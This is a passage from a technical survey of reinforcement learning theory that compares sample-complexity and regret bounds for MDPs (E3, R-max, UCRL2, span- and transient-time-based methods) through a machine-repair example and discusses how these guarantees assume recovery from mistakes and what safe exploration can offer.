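Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, reduced the dependence on the horizon to a single factor of H. Part of the improvement comes from accounting for the variance of the transitions. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1, and at each step the agent stays there with probability P and otherwise moves to a state that gives no reward. When P is close to 1, the agent stays for a long time, so a small error in P matters most. But the outcome of a single trial also varies little, so the agent needs fewer trials to estimate P. Earlier proofs used a bound that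 ignores this lower variance, so they assumed the greatest sensitivity to errors and the highest variance at once.

Lattimore and Hutter's upper bound assumes that each action leads to at most two next states and that the agent knows which states these are, as in the repair example. Without this assumption, their bound has an extra factor of N. They also proved a lower bound of NkH/ε², which matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors for MDPs of this restricted kind. The lower bound has the same form as Jin and Sidford's lower bound for learners with a simulator, with H in place of the mixing time.

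The most recent algorithm in the table comes from *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025). The agent plans with a weighted average of its estimated reward for an action and its uncertainty about that action, giving the uncertainty more weight the less often it has tried the action. Ma and Lee say it is the first algorithm without a simulator to match the lower bound for general discounted MDPs, though it does so only when ε is at most 1/N.

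Ma and Lee also bound the total shortfall, which they call regret. This is the sum of how far the agent's policy is below the best possible at each state it visits, so it is less strict than regret against a policy that never made the agent's mistakes. A small number of bad steps doesn't imply a small total shortfall, or vice versa. An agent that always falls short by 0.9ε has no bad steps, but its total grows by 0.9ε every step. An agent that makes one serious mistake at each of steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a total that grows very slowly, but its bad steps never end.

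Much of the other recent work concerns episodic learning, in which the agent starts again after a fixed number of steps. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports bounds for this setting that are optimal up to logarithmic factors, and explains that a PAC bound that holds for every ε at once also gives a bound on regret. These results don't carry over directly to one unbroken run because, as *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, an episode can be near-optimal as a whole and still contain steps from which the agent acts badly.

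With a simulator, the discounted problem is nearly settled. Zurek and Chen prove in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* that about NkH/ε² samples, times a factor of log(Nk/δ), are enough at any accuracy. For a single run, Ma and Lee's bound has an extra term, N²kH/ε. With 1,000 states and ε = 0.1, this term is 100 times as large as NkH/ε².

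## Diameter, bias span and transient time as other measures

Kakade's criterion does not use a mixing time, but it requires the user to choose a horizon. Most later theory keeps the long-run average reward as the benchmark and describes the environment with another measure. These measures differ mainly in which policies they describe. The ε-return mixing time describes the policy the learner competes with, from every starting state.

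### The diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the diameter. For each ordered pair of states, take the policy that travels from the one to the other in the fewest steps on average. The diameter D is the longest of these expected travel times:

$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\right].$$

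The diameter D allows a different policy for each pair of start and target states. In the repair example with p = 0.01, the careless policy gets from W to B in one step, and any policy needs 100 steps on average to get from B to W, so D = 100. An MDP has a finite diameter if and only if it is communicating.

Jaksch and colleagues chose the diameter D because a learner that tries a poor action may end up in a "bad part" of the MDP and need up to D steps to get back. Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic like R-max, but its optimism fades gradually. It considers every MDP statistically compatible with its data, picks the one that allows the highest long-run return, and follows the best policy for that MDP. It plans again once it has doubled its trials of some action in some state. It needs to know N and k, but not D.

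For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret after n steps is at most

$$34\,D\,N\sqrt{k\,n\,\log(n/\delta)}.$$

The average loss per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√n and falls below ε after about D²N²k/ε² steps. In the repair example at ε = 0.1, that is 8 million steps, or about 6 × 10¹¹ with the paper's constants and logarithm at δ = 0.01. E3's bound was 3.2 × 10²² without its constants. Jaksch and colleagues show that for any algorithm there is an MDP of diameter D on which the expected regret is at least 0.015√(DNkn), so regret must depend on D in the worst case.

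### Why the return mixing time is ten times larger

Jaksch and colleagues remark that it is easy to construct MDPs of diameter D whose ε-return mixing time is about D/ε. The repair example is one, with a diameter of 100 and an ε-return mixing time of 1,000. The 100 units of reward lost in a breakdown add to the regret once, however long the run is, whereas the return mixing time is the time until that loss averages out to ε per step.

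E3's polynomial then raises the parameter to the fifth power, so its bound grows as 1/ε¹¹ in the repair example. This gives a regret bound of order n^(10/11). Jaksch and colleagues put the best regret bound obtainable from E3 and R-max at order n^(2/3), even without counting the mixing time's extra dependence on ε. UCRL2's bound is of order n^(1/2).

The return mixing time still appears in one of UCRL2's regret bounds. If the best policy's long-run return exceeds the second-best return by a gap g, UCRL2's expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps n. The bound also has an additive term that depends on how long each policy's average return takes to get within g/2 of its long-run value and stay there. This term depends on all policies, including bad ones, but doesn't grow with n.

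### The bias span

The diameter takes into account travel to states that nobody wants to reach. If carelessness breaks the machine only one time in a thousand, going from W to B takes 1,000 steps on average, so D rises from 100 to 1,000. If nothing can break the machine, D is infinite. A safer machine therefore has a larger diameter, which seems wrong for a measure of how hard learning is.

The bias span of an optimal policy is 100 in all three cases. It describes a single good policy and is measured in lost reward instead of steps. Bartlett and Tewari prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the span never exceeds the diameter. An agent in any state could travel to the state with the highest bias and act optimally from there. Each step gives up at most the optimal long-run return, which is at most 1, so the difference in bias is at most the length of the trip. The bound depends only on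 trips to that state, and Bartlett and Tewari call the longest of them the one-way diameter.

These measures can differ greatly. In the earlier example, a state pays 0.9 and leads, with probability 0.001 per step, to an absorbing state that pays 1. The span is 100, the one-way diameter is 1,000 and the diameter is infinite. Bartlett and Tewari also discuss a diameter that requires a single optimal policy to travel between every pair of states. It is infinite in the repair example because the careful policy never goes from W to B.

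Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm, REGAL, works like UCRL2 but subtracts a penalty proportional to the span when it picks its optimistic MDP. Its regret is of order span·N√(kn), up to logarithms, in any weakly communicating MDP. The right penalty depends on how often the agent will visit each state before it next plans, so nobody can run the algorithm as stated. Bartlett and Tewari offer one version that needs an upper bound on the span and another that doesn't. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) reports a mistake in the proof for the second version.

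The lower bound also looks wrong. It is of order d√(Nkn), where d is the one-way diameter, but later algorithms achieve √(span·N·k·n), and the span is at most d. The proof sketch appears to need about d²n trials in a run of only n steps.

*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) traces those later algorithms. Zhang and Ji's 2019 method reached a regret of √(span·N·k·n), but it has no efficient implementation and must be given the span. Boone and Zhang's 2024 algorithm is efficient and doesn't need the span, but its bound reaches the optimal rate only after span¹⁰N⁴⁰k²⁰ steps, which is about 10³⁸ in the repair example. Zamir and colleagues reduce this to span²N³k, or 160,000 steps, and to 1,600 if the agent is given the span. They prove that some penalty for not knowing the span is unavoidable. Once the optimal rate applies, the regret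 in the repair example is about 20√n. An agent given the span therefore averages within 0.1 of optimal after about 40,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### What a simulator changes

All of these regret bounds are for a single run, in which each breakdown keeps the agent in B for about 100 steps. With a simulator, a breakdown takes one sample, and the learner is judged only on the policy it outputs at the end.

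Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, prove that about

$$\frac{N\,k\cdot\text{span}}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

samples are enough in weakly communicating MDPs, up to logarithms, which matches the known lower bound. In the repair example this is 40,000, the same as the leading term for a single run. Where every mistake is recoverable, then, the simulator seems to save surprisingly little in the long run. Its advantages are in the early steps and in MDPs outside this class.

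Zurek and Chen solve a discounted problem instead of the average-reward one, as Wang, Wang and Yang did in 2022. The factor 1/ε reappears in the planning horizon L, which has to be about span/ε. In the repair example that is 1,000 steps, the same as the return mixing time, though they use a constant 12 times larger. The earlier analysis needed span/ε³ samples for each action in each state. Zurek and Chen improve on this with a better estimate of how much the total discounted reward varies.

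The number of samples needed grows as L times the variance of that total, divided by (εL)², where εL is the allowed error. The total is at most L, so its variance is at most L², which gives L/ε² = span/ε³ samples. Zurek and Chen bound the variance more tightly by cutting the horizon into blocks of as many steps as the span. Each block changes the total by only about the span, because the state at the end of the block affects the rest of the total only through its bias. Each of the L/span blocks therefore adds at most about span² to the variance, so the variance is at most about span·L. In the repair example, this lowers the bound on the variance from 1,000,000 to 100,000, and the number of samples falls by the same factor of ten.

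This method needs an upper bound on the span, and Zurek and Chen show that a learner can't in general get a useful one from data. For any number of samples, there are two four-state MDPs, one with span 1 and the other with an arbitrarily large span, that the learner can't reliably tell apart. They took this as a sign that it would be hard to avoid needing to know the span. A year later, however, *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* achieved the same rate, which matches the best span-based bound, without that knowledge. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (2025) also needs no prior knowledge and doesn't store a model of the MDP, but its bound is larger by a factor of the span, which gives 4 million samples in the repair example.

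The span also depends on which MDP it is computed for. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers learners that must do well even if the true transition probabilities differ somewhat from the nominal ones. It defines a second span for this worst case and shows that the two spans can take unrelated values. A small span in the nominal MDP therefore does not guarantee that the robust problem is easy.

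### Transient time

In MDPs that are not weakly communicating, the span can fail completely to reflect the difficulty of the problem. Zurek and Chen give a three-state example. From state 1, the agent can move to state 2, which gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. Or it can take an action that gives a reward of 1 and keeps it in state 1, except that with a small probability, such as 0.001, it moves to state 3, which gives a reward of 0 forever.

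The best policy moves to state 2. From each starting state it earns its long-run return on every step, so its bias is zero in every state and its span is 0. But a learner needs about 1,000 samples of the tempting action to see the move to state 3 once, and until then the action appears to give a reward of 1 forever. Even with a perfect model, a discounted agent prefers the tempting action unless its effective horizon exceeds about 1,000 steps.

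The return mixing time likewise does not reflect the difficulty. The best policy's return is at its long-run value from the first step, so its return mixing time is 1. E3's guarantee is trivial here because it is based on a policy's return from its worst starting state, and every policy earns 0 from state 3.

Zurek and Chen therefore add a parameter called the transient time, written B (unrelated to the broken state). An MDP has transient time at most B if, under every deterministic policy and from every starting state, the expected number of steps before the agent reaches a state that recurs under that policy is at most B. This is a weak requirement on each policy, because which recurrent states the agent reaches may depend on the starting state or on chance. In the three-state example the transient time is 1,000, because of the policy that keeps taking the tempting action. In the repair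 example it is 100, because of the careful policy started with a broken machine.

They argue that the parameter is necessary by proving a lower bound. For any transient time B, there are MDPs with span 0 in which the learner needs on the order of B·log(Nk)/ε² samples for each action in each state. Their algorithm matches this with N·k·(span + B)/ε² samples in total, for any finite MDP. The algorithm needs to know a bound on span + B, and *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity* leaves the extension to multichain MDPs as future work. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound that is also proportional to the transient time, for agents that must satisfy a constraint as well as earn reward.

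These are all simulator results. In a single run, a learner that tries the tempting action 1,000 times will probably end up in state 3, and nothing it learns afterward will let it leave.

### Requiring every policy to mix

Jin and Sidford, and later Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, assume that the standard mixing times of all deterministic policies have a common upper bound. The smallest such bound is the uniform mixing time. E3 requires much less, since only the average return of the policy it competes with has to settle. Other policies may cycle forever or have several separate sets of recurring states.

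The table gives each measure for the repair example with p = 0.01, for a version of it in which the machine cannot break, and for p = 1, where repairs always take one step.

| Measure | Whose behavior | p = 0.01 | Unbreakable, p = 0.01 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-return mixing time, ε = 0.1 | The comparison policy (careful) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Diameter | The best policy for each journey | 100 | Infinite | 1 |
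| Bias span | An optimal policy | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Transient time | Every policy, until it settles | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Uniform mixing time | Every policy | 138 | 138 | Infinite |

With p = 1, the careless policy alternates between W and B and never mixes, so the uniform mixing time is infinite, although this is otherwise the easiest version of the problem. The careless policy's long-run behavior is irrelevant to a learner. The last two columns also show that neither the diameter nor the uniform mixing time bounds the other.

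Wang, Blanchet and Glynn defend the assumption by pointing out that, in many engineering and management settings, any viable policy must be stable and will converge to a steady state. This is a good reason to expect sensible policies to mix, but the assumption also covers policies that no operator would use.

Where the uniform mixing assumption holds, the span is at most 8 times the uniform mixing time and the transient time at most 4 times. The mixing time can be far larger than the span, for instance when every state gives the same reward. Related assumptions also make exploration easier in a single run. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* presents two algorithms that store no model. One has regret of order n^(2/3) in weakly communicating MDPs. The other has regret of order √n, but only if every policy keeps visiting every state,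 which is not the case in the repair example.

Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, require only one policy to mix, instead of all policies. They assume that the learner already has this reference policy, and they penalize the learner for moving away from it. Every learned policy then keeps at least some fraction of the reference policy's probability for each action, and so inherits some of its mixing. A stronger penalty speeds up learning but takes the result further from the optimum.

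Their reference policy has to be able to reach every state from every other, which the careful policy can't do. In the repair example, the reference policy would have to be careless occasionally, and with a fixed penalty the learned policies would keep breaking the machine from time to time.

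## What the mixing time assumes about recovering from a bad action

An agent that occasionally breaks the machine can still earn a good average if someone repairs it soon enough. E3's guarantee relies on such recovery, although Kearns and Singh never state it as a condition. It does so because of how E3 explores and because the definition of the mixing time includes the words "for all i".

### Why E3 has to recover

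E3 tries every action in every state that it can readily reach. Balanced wandering ignores the outcomes of earlier trials. If the agent doesn't know the benchmark return, it also heads for an unknown state whenever some plan gives it at least a 0.05 chance of reaching one within T steps (for ε = 0.1 and Rmax = 1).

In the repair example, an agent that starts in W is therefore careless by its second step. Knowing that a return of 1 is possible wouldn't help the agent, because E3 exploits only in known states, and W becomes known only after m_known careless actions.

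The agent starts exploiting from whatever state its exploration leaves it in. The proof requires an expected return close to the benchmark in every block of T steps, and each block starts where the previous block or the last attempt to explore ended. If the agent kept starting blocks in a state from which no plan could earn that much in T steps, its average return would fall short.

The condition must hold for all states i, so the comparison policy has to come within ε of its long-run return over the next T steps even from states it would never enter by itself. A good plan therefore exists wherever the agent is. Under this condition, a breakdown of the careful policy with p = 0.01 can reduce the reward over the following 1,000 steps by at most εT = 100 units.

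In a finite unichain MDP, every policy has a finite mixing time for every ε, so requiring T to be finite adds no further assumption. The unichain assumption guarantees that the agent can always get back to the best long-run return after a bad action, and T measures how long this takes.

The agent may not get back to the states it has left. Suppose the original machine eventually wears out even with careful use, and the owner replaces it when it breaks with one that a careful agent can run forever. An agent that breaks the original on its first step never sees it again. The guarantee still holds because the replacement gives the same reward.

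The agent doesn't get back the reward it lost, either, although a long run makes the loss negligible in the average.

### Slower repairs mean more breakdowns

As p falls, the careful policy's mixing time grows as 1/(pε), and E3's bound grows as the fifth power of that mixing time. The table uses ε = 0.1 and leaves out constants and logarithms, as before.

| p | Mixing time of the careful policy | Trials of the careless action | E3's bound on steps |
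|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10²² |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10³² |

Each time p falls by a factor of ten, the bound grows by a factor of 100,000. The longer wait after each breakdown accounts for a factor of ten, and additional breakdowns account for the remaining factor of 10,000.

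E3 therefore has to break the machine most often when repairs are slowest, whereas a sensible operator would do the reverse. The careless action always leads to B, and a few hundred trials would leave little doubt about that. But E3 counts a state as known based only on the number of trials, regardless of their outcomes or the reward lost. R-max applies a similar rule to any action it tries.

Over a run of fixed length, a slow enough repair is almost as bad as no repair. If the machine breaks at the start of a million-step run and the agent is careful from then on, its expected average reaches 0.9 only if p is at least about 0.00001. With a fixed T, the guarantee becomes useless at much larger values of p. At T = 1,000 and p = 0.005, the careful policy's mixing time is 2,000, which is longer than T, so the benchmark is the careless policy's return of 0.005.

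### When nobody repairs the machine

At p = 0 the careful policy has a long-run return of 1 from W and 0 from B. The unichain definition no longer applies, because it compares the return from every starting state with a single long-run return.

The word "ergodic" is also misleading here. At p = 0, the careless policy is ergodic in Kearns and Singh's sense because it always ends in B and so has a single stationary distribution. The careful policy is not, because it stays in whichever state it starts in.

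Section 7 of the 2002 paper offers two ways to handle multichain MDPs. The simpler one requires only that, after polynomial time, the agent is in a state from which it has a near-optimal policy. An agent that has broken the machine meets this condition immediately, because every policy is optimal from state B.

The alternative is to change the definitions. Each starting state now has its own long-run return, and the ε-return mixing time of π is the smallest T such that

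$$\left|U^{\pi}(i,T')-U^{\pi}(i)\right|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }T'\ge T\text{ and all states }i.$$

The benchmark is the best worst-case return among the policies that mix in time T:

$$\mathrm{opt}(\Pi_M^{T,\varepsilon})=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_M^{T,\varepsilon}}\ \min_i\,U^{\pi}(i).$$

With these definitions, the careful policy's mixing time is 1, because it earns its long-run return from the first step in either state. Every policy's worst long-run return is 0, so the benchmark is 0 for every T. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only an average reward above −ε. An agent that is careful once, then careless, and earns a total of 2 meets that guarantee.

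With p = 10⁻¹², the careful policy has a mixing time of 10¹³, and the benchmark at that T is 1. With p = 0, the mixing time is 1, the benchmark is 0, and E3's bound falls to 3.2 × 10⁷ steps at T = 1. An operator with a broken machine could not tell these two cases apart in any realistic time. Slow recovery lengthens the mixing time, but impossible recovery lowers the benchmark instead, and the mixing time then no longer measures recovery.

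Kearns and Singh call the change to the benchmark "small and necessary". It is a small edit to the definitions, and E3 needs it to satisfy a theorem of this kind because E3 breaks the machine. But it lowers the guarantee to the return of the worst trap. If a broken machine still ran at half speed and gave a reward of 0.5, the benchmark would be 0.5, however much the careful policy earned from W.

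The minimum also includes traps the agent can't reach. Suppose nothing can break the machine, and p = 0. An agent that starts in W then earns 1 per step whatever it does, yet the benchmark is still 0 because of B. Taking the minimum only over states the agent can reach from its starting state would correct this, but would not help when the agent can break the machine.

Brafman and Tennenholtz, who also use the worst state, say that it probably makes sense to consider only a set of states that are not too hard to reach from one another. They note that in irreducible games the best worst-case return over starting states equals the best return from any single starting state. At p = 0 the first is 0 and the second is 1. The sets they describe would be {W} and {B}, and an agent that tries both actions in W ends up in {B}.

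The same thing happens to E3's substitute for a reset. Strehl and Littman explain that a long enough run must visit some state repeatedly, and that the analysis can treat this state as "a kind of post hoc starting state". When p = 0, the repeated state is B.

### A unichain machine that wears out

A unichain MDP can also contain an irreversible loss. Suppose nobody repairs the machine and even the careful action breaks it with probability 0.001 per step. Every policy then ends in B, so the MDP is unichain and the original definition applies. The long-run return is 0 for every policy and starting state, so B is not a trap as defined earlier, because the agent had no positive long-run return to lose.

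A careful agent would still earn about 1,000 before the machine failed, whereas E3 earns one or two. If the careful action broke the machine only once in a billion steps, E3 would give up about a billion units of reward. The long-run average reward is the same for both agents, so E3 meets its guarantee.

If repairs do happen, the careful policy's long-run return is p/(p + 0.001), which falls from 0.91 at p = 0.01 to 0.5 at p = 0.001 and 0.09 at p = 0.0001. As p falls, the mixing time levels off at about 10,000 instead of growing without limit. Slower repairs gradually lower the benchmark, so even in a unichain MDP, a finite mixing time doesn't mean that the agent can recover a high return.

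The table compares the measures from earlier sections when nobody repairs the machine. For Kakade's count, the agent is careless on its second step and the horizon is 1,000 steps.

| Measure (ε = 0.1) | Careful action never breaks the machine | Careful action breaks it with probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| E3: mixing time of the careful policy | 1 | 10,000 |
| E3: benchmark | 0 | 0 |
| R-max: mixing time of the careful policy | 1 | 1 |
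| R-max: benchmark from the worst state | 0 | 0 |
| Kakade's count of bad steps | 2 | 2 |
| Diameter | Infinite | Infinite |
| Bias span of the careful policy | 0 | 1,000 |
| Transient time | 1 | 1,000 |

In the first column, only the diameter indicates any danger, but it is also infinite for a machine that nothing can break. Kakade's count includes the two steps before the breakdown but none after it, because the agent acts optimally once the machine is broken.

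This matches a less obvious form of the assumption that errors are recoverable, which *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes. Some definitions of regret take the agent's earlier errors as given, so they allow a catastrophic error as long as the agent does as well as possible afterwards. The paper objects that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

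The bias span and the transient time suggest that the problem in the first column is easy, and it is easy with a simulator. Zurek and Chen's bound for general MDPs gives 400 samples at p = 0, compared with 80,000 at p = 0.01. The smaller sample count doesn't help in a single run, because the agent has to break the machine to collect the samples.

### "Youthful mistakes"

Kearns and Singh say that averaging lets a learner recover from "youthful mistakes", by which they mean low return early in learning. This treats a mistake as reward the agent failed to collect, and ignores the possibility that it also leaves the agent in a worse position.

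The claim is correct for the long-run average in unichain MDPs, the only kind the paper covers at that point. Averaging is only part of the reason, because it makes a one-time loss negligible but not a loss that the agent suffers on every step after the mistake. Recovery therefore depends on the environment as well as on averaging, and the paper mentions only averaging.

In the discounted case, E3 only has to find a policy that is near-optimal from the agent's current state. At p = 0, it would break the machine, try both actions in B until B was known, and then halt with a policy that is exactly optimal from B.

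### Is T only a benchmark?

One could object that T only determines which policies the agent competes with and is not an assumption about the world, since the theorem covers every finite MDP and every T. If the good policies mix slowly, the agent needs more time or has to accept a lower benchmark. On this view, *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* is wrong to say that Kakade removed a mixing time "assumption".

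The theorem holds without any assumption about recovery, as the objection says, but a high benchmark at a given T is possible only in some environments. If the benchmark is b, then by definition some policy averages at least b − ε over any T or more steps, from every state. E3's guarantee is therefore useful only in an MDP where the agent can earn a good return from any state within T steps.

In MDPs where the agent can't recover from a bad action, the theorem is true but guarantees little. Anyone who cites it as a reason to expect E3 to do well in a particular environment has to assume that the agent can recover there, even if they call T a benchmark.

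### Later criticism

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) cite E3 and R-max among the provably efficient exploration methods and say that most such methods rely on ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. (This property is called "communicating" here.) Informally, they describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". In their view, researchers present ergodicity as a "harmless technical assumption", although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A robot helicopter learning to fly, for example, can't recover by itself after a crash.

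They add that the guarantees no longer hold when the assumption fails. This is slightly wrong for E3, because the multichain version of the theorem still holds at p = 0, but its benchmark is then 0, which an agent with a broken machine also meets. Their practical complaint is still fair, since a user gains nothing from such a guarantee.

Their own proposal starts from the agent's probabilistic beliefs about how the environment works. A policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random time, some return policy would bring it back to its home state with probability at least δ. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that the careless action breaks the machine permanently. If it took that action immediately, its chance of returning to W would be only about 0.5, so it would not do this at δ = 0.8.

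However, the criterion does not limit how long the return takes. If the agent is certain that p is positive, every policy in the repair example is safe for any δ, even if p is 10⁻¹². The return mixing time does measure how long recovery takes, but it drops to 1 when recovery becomes impossible.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show that leaving a state can be unsafe even when a way back exists. In one of their examples, the agent is sure that it can return to its starting state but doesn't know which of two actions leads there. A short mixing time likewise doesn't mean that the agent knows how to recover. E3 has to find the way back by trying actions, which works only if it can recover from every wrong attempt.

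*Ergodic* has also come to mean that a policy lets the agent recover from any state it visits. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes Moldovan and Abbeel's ergodic policies this way. At p = 0 this meaning is almost the reverse of Kearns and Singh's. An agent that starts in W and follows the careful policy can always get back to W, while the careless policy, which is ergodic in Kearns and Singh's sense, leaves the agent in B forever.

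*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) assumes recoverability, meaning that switching to the optimal policy at any time recovers most of the value. This is closer to what E3's proof needs. The paper contrasts recoverability with ergodicity, which it describes as requiring a return to the starting state under every policy. Similarly, the "for all i" condition in E3's definition concerns only the comparison policy.

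The recoverability assumption allows more time for recovery as the agent's effective horizon grows. Weakly communicating environments with finitely many states satisfy it if the horizon grows without limit. In the repair example with p = 0.01, a repair takes 100 steps on average, which is 10% of a 1,000-step horizon but only 0.1% of a 100,000-step horizon.

According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, most approaches with theoretical guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. E3's multichain theorem fits neither group exactly, because it allows a fatal mistake in a single run, with no further attempts, and sets the benchmark low enough that the guarantee still holds.

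*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) says that much of the field "assumes away the problem" by studying only ergodic MDPs. It argues that its own negative results partly justify this choice, because they show how poor a learner's prospects are without ergodicity, but that they also undermine the real-world relevance of guarantees that depend on it.

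## Whether any learner could do better when mistakes are permanent

When nobody repairs the machine, E3's guarantee falls to the return from the worst state, which is 0. Brafman and Tennenholtz's guarantee for R-max also uses the worst state. They expected readers to object that this makes learning too easy and to ask why the learner shouldn't aim for the best return from its initial state. They answer that the worst state is "the only reasonable choice".

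Suppose action a is right in state s, and any other action leads to a state with a very low value. A learner without prior knowledge can find out that a is right only by trying the other actions and comparing the results, so it has to be able to return to s. It can therefore learn to act well only in states it can visit many times.

### Two machines that look alike

The argument can be made precise with two possible worlds. Each has a machine with a left and a right button that gives a reward of 1 per step while it works. In one world, the left button breaks the machine permanently and the right button is harmless. In the other, the buttons' effects are swapped.

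Let q be the probability that the learner presses the left button first. This probability is the same in both worlds, because the learner has seen nothing that distinguishes them. Its expected long-run return is at most 1 − q where the left button is harmful and at most q where the right one is. These bounds add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the learner's expected return is at most 1/2, although a policy that presses the harmless button there earns 1. The learner's expected regret in that world is at least (n − 1)/2 after n steps. More time or a better algorithm wouldn't help, since the learner has no data when it makes the choice.

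The bound gets worse with more such choices. Suppose the agent has to pass through ten rooms to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per step, and in each of the ten rooms one of two buttons locks it in forever without reward. The buttons can be arranged in 1,024 ways, each a different world. Any learner's chances of getting through sum to at most 1 over these worlds, so in some world its chance is below one in a thousand. As the number of rooms grows, the best return any learner can guarantee in every world falls towards 0, the return from the worst state.

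In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Russell and two co-authors call the two-world version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They list three ways around it: assuming that the agent can recover from every error, giving it prior knowledge, or letting it ask for help.

### Is the worst state the only reasonable benchmark?

The argument shows that no learner can guarantee the best return from the initial state, but it doesn't show that the benchmark has to be the worst state. E3 presses both buttons, so its long-run return is 0 in both worlds. A learner that picks a button at random and presses it forever has an expected return of 1/2 in either world, which is the most any learner can guarantee.

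Brafman and Tennenholtz's benchmark includes states that the agent can never reach, but their reasoning also seems to support leaving those states out. By their argument, the agent can learn to act well in whatever states it keeps visiting, and those may all yield higher returns than the worst state in the MDP.

A different pair of worlds gives a better defense of E3. The left button now pays 0.5 per step and is known to be safe. The right button permanently breaks the machine in the trap world, but in the jackpot world it takes the agent to a state that pays 1 forever. The jackpot world has no traps, and pressing the right button there has a return mixing time of 5 at ε = 0.1, so E3's benchmark is 1 from T = 5 on. To meet E3's guarantee with probability 1 − δ, a learner has to press the right button with at least that probability. The two worlds look the same until it does, so it is just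 as likely to press the button in the trap world, which would reduce its long-run return to 0.

Any learner that matches E3's guarantee in the jackpot world, however it explores, must therefore almost certainly break the machine in the trap world. A learner can do better in the trap world only by doing worse in the jackpot world. If the probability that it ever presses the right button is q, its expected return is at most 0.5(1 − q) in the trap world and about 0.5 + 0.5q in the jackpot world. With q = 1/2, these are 0.25 and 0.75.

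There are reasonable benchmarks in between, and which one to choose depends on how likely and how bad the traps are. A learner with a prior belief can weigh the likelihood and severity of traps directly. If it cares only about the long-run return, it should press the right button when it thinks the jackpot world is more likely than the trap world.

Another benchmark is the best return from wherever the agent now is. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches this benchmark. As under Kakade's criterion, the agent isn't penalized for having broken a machine. Cohen, Catt and Hutter show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this seemingly modest requirement is dangerous.

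Their theorem relies on the No Heaven Assumption, which says that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what they call "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

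The proof uses the jackpot idea repeatedly. Suppose the agent eventually stops pressing the right button. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more press. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop pressing the button. If each press has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one eventually will, and in the trap world the first one does.

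The original repair example doesn't meet the No Heaven Assumption, because a careful agent receives the maximum reward forever. But the assumption holds if the working machine gives a reward of 0.9 and the agent thinks a reward of 1 is possible. Cohen and colleagues add that the three leading asymptotically optimal agents get themselves destroyed or incapacitated whether or not the assumption holds.

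They contrast these agents with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior over computable environments. AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Given their theorem, they find this reasonable, which seems right.

### Exploring only where return is likely

Prior knowledge helps by letting the learner treat some possible environments as unlikely. Moldovan and Abbeel use it to restrict exploration to δ-safe policies, under which the agent is likely to be able to return to its starting state. δ is a probability under the agent's beliefs about the environment, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those beliefs are.

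The restriction applies to whole policies because the risk depends on how often the agent takes an action, which a list of permitted actions cannot specify. An action that breaks the machine one time in a hundred leaves it working with probability 0.99 after one use, but with probability 0.00004 after a thousand.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They replace the range of possible environments with a single average one and subtract a penalty for uncertainty about each transition. They then solve two standard optimization problems, first finding the best policy for returning home and then, with that policy fixed, the best exploration policy that meets the safety level. The agent takes one action, updates its belief and repeats the process.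 This method can add a safety constraint to any exploration algorithm that uses bonuses for unfamiliar actions, including R-max.

The stricter condition can reject a policy that is very likely safe. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the left button is harmless and certain that the right one is fatal, and that recall comes after nine steps on average. Pressing the left button until recall is 99.1% safe. The average environment, however, treats each press as a new 1% risk, although one harmless press would show that the button is safe. With the penalty included, the method computes a safety of only 0.75, so it would reject the policy at δ = 0.8. The method also can't supply the knowledge that is missing in the two-world argument, so with even odds on the two buttons, the true safety is 0.55 at best and no policy qualifies.

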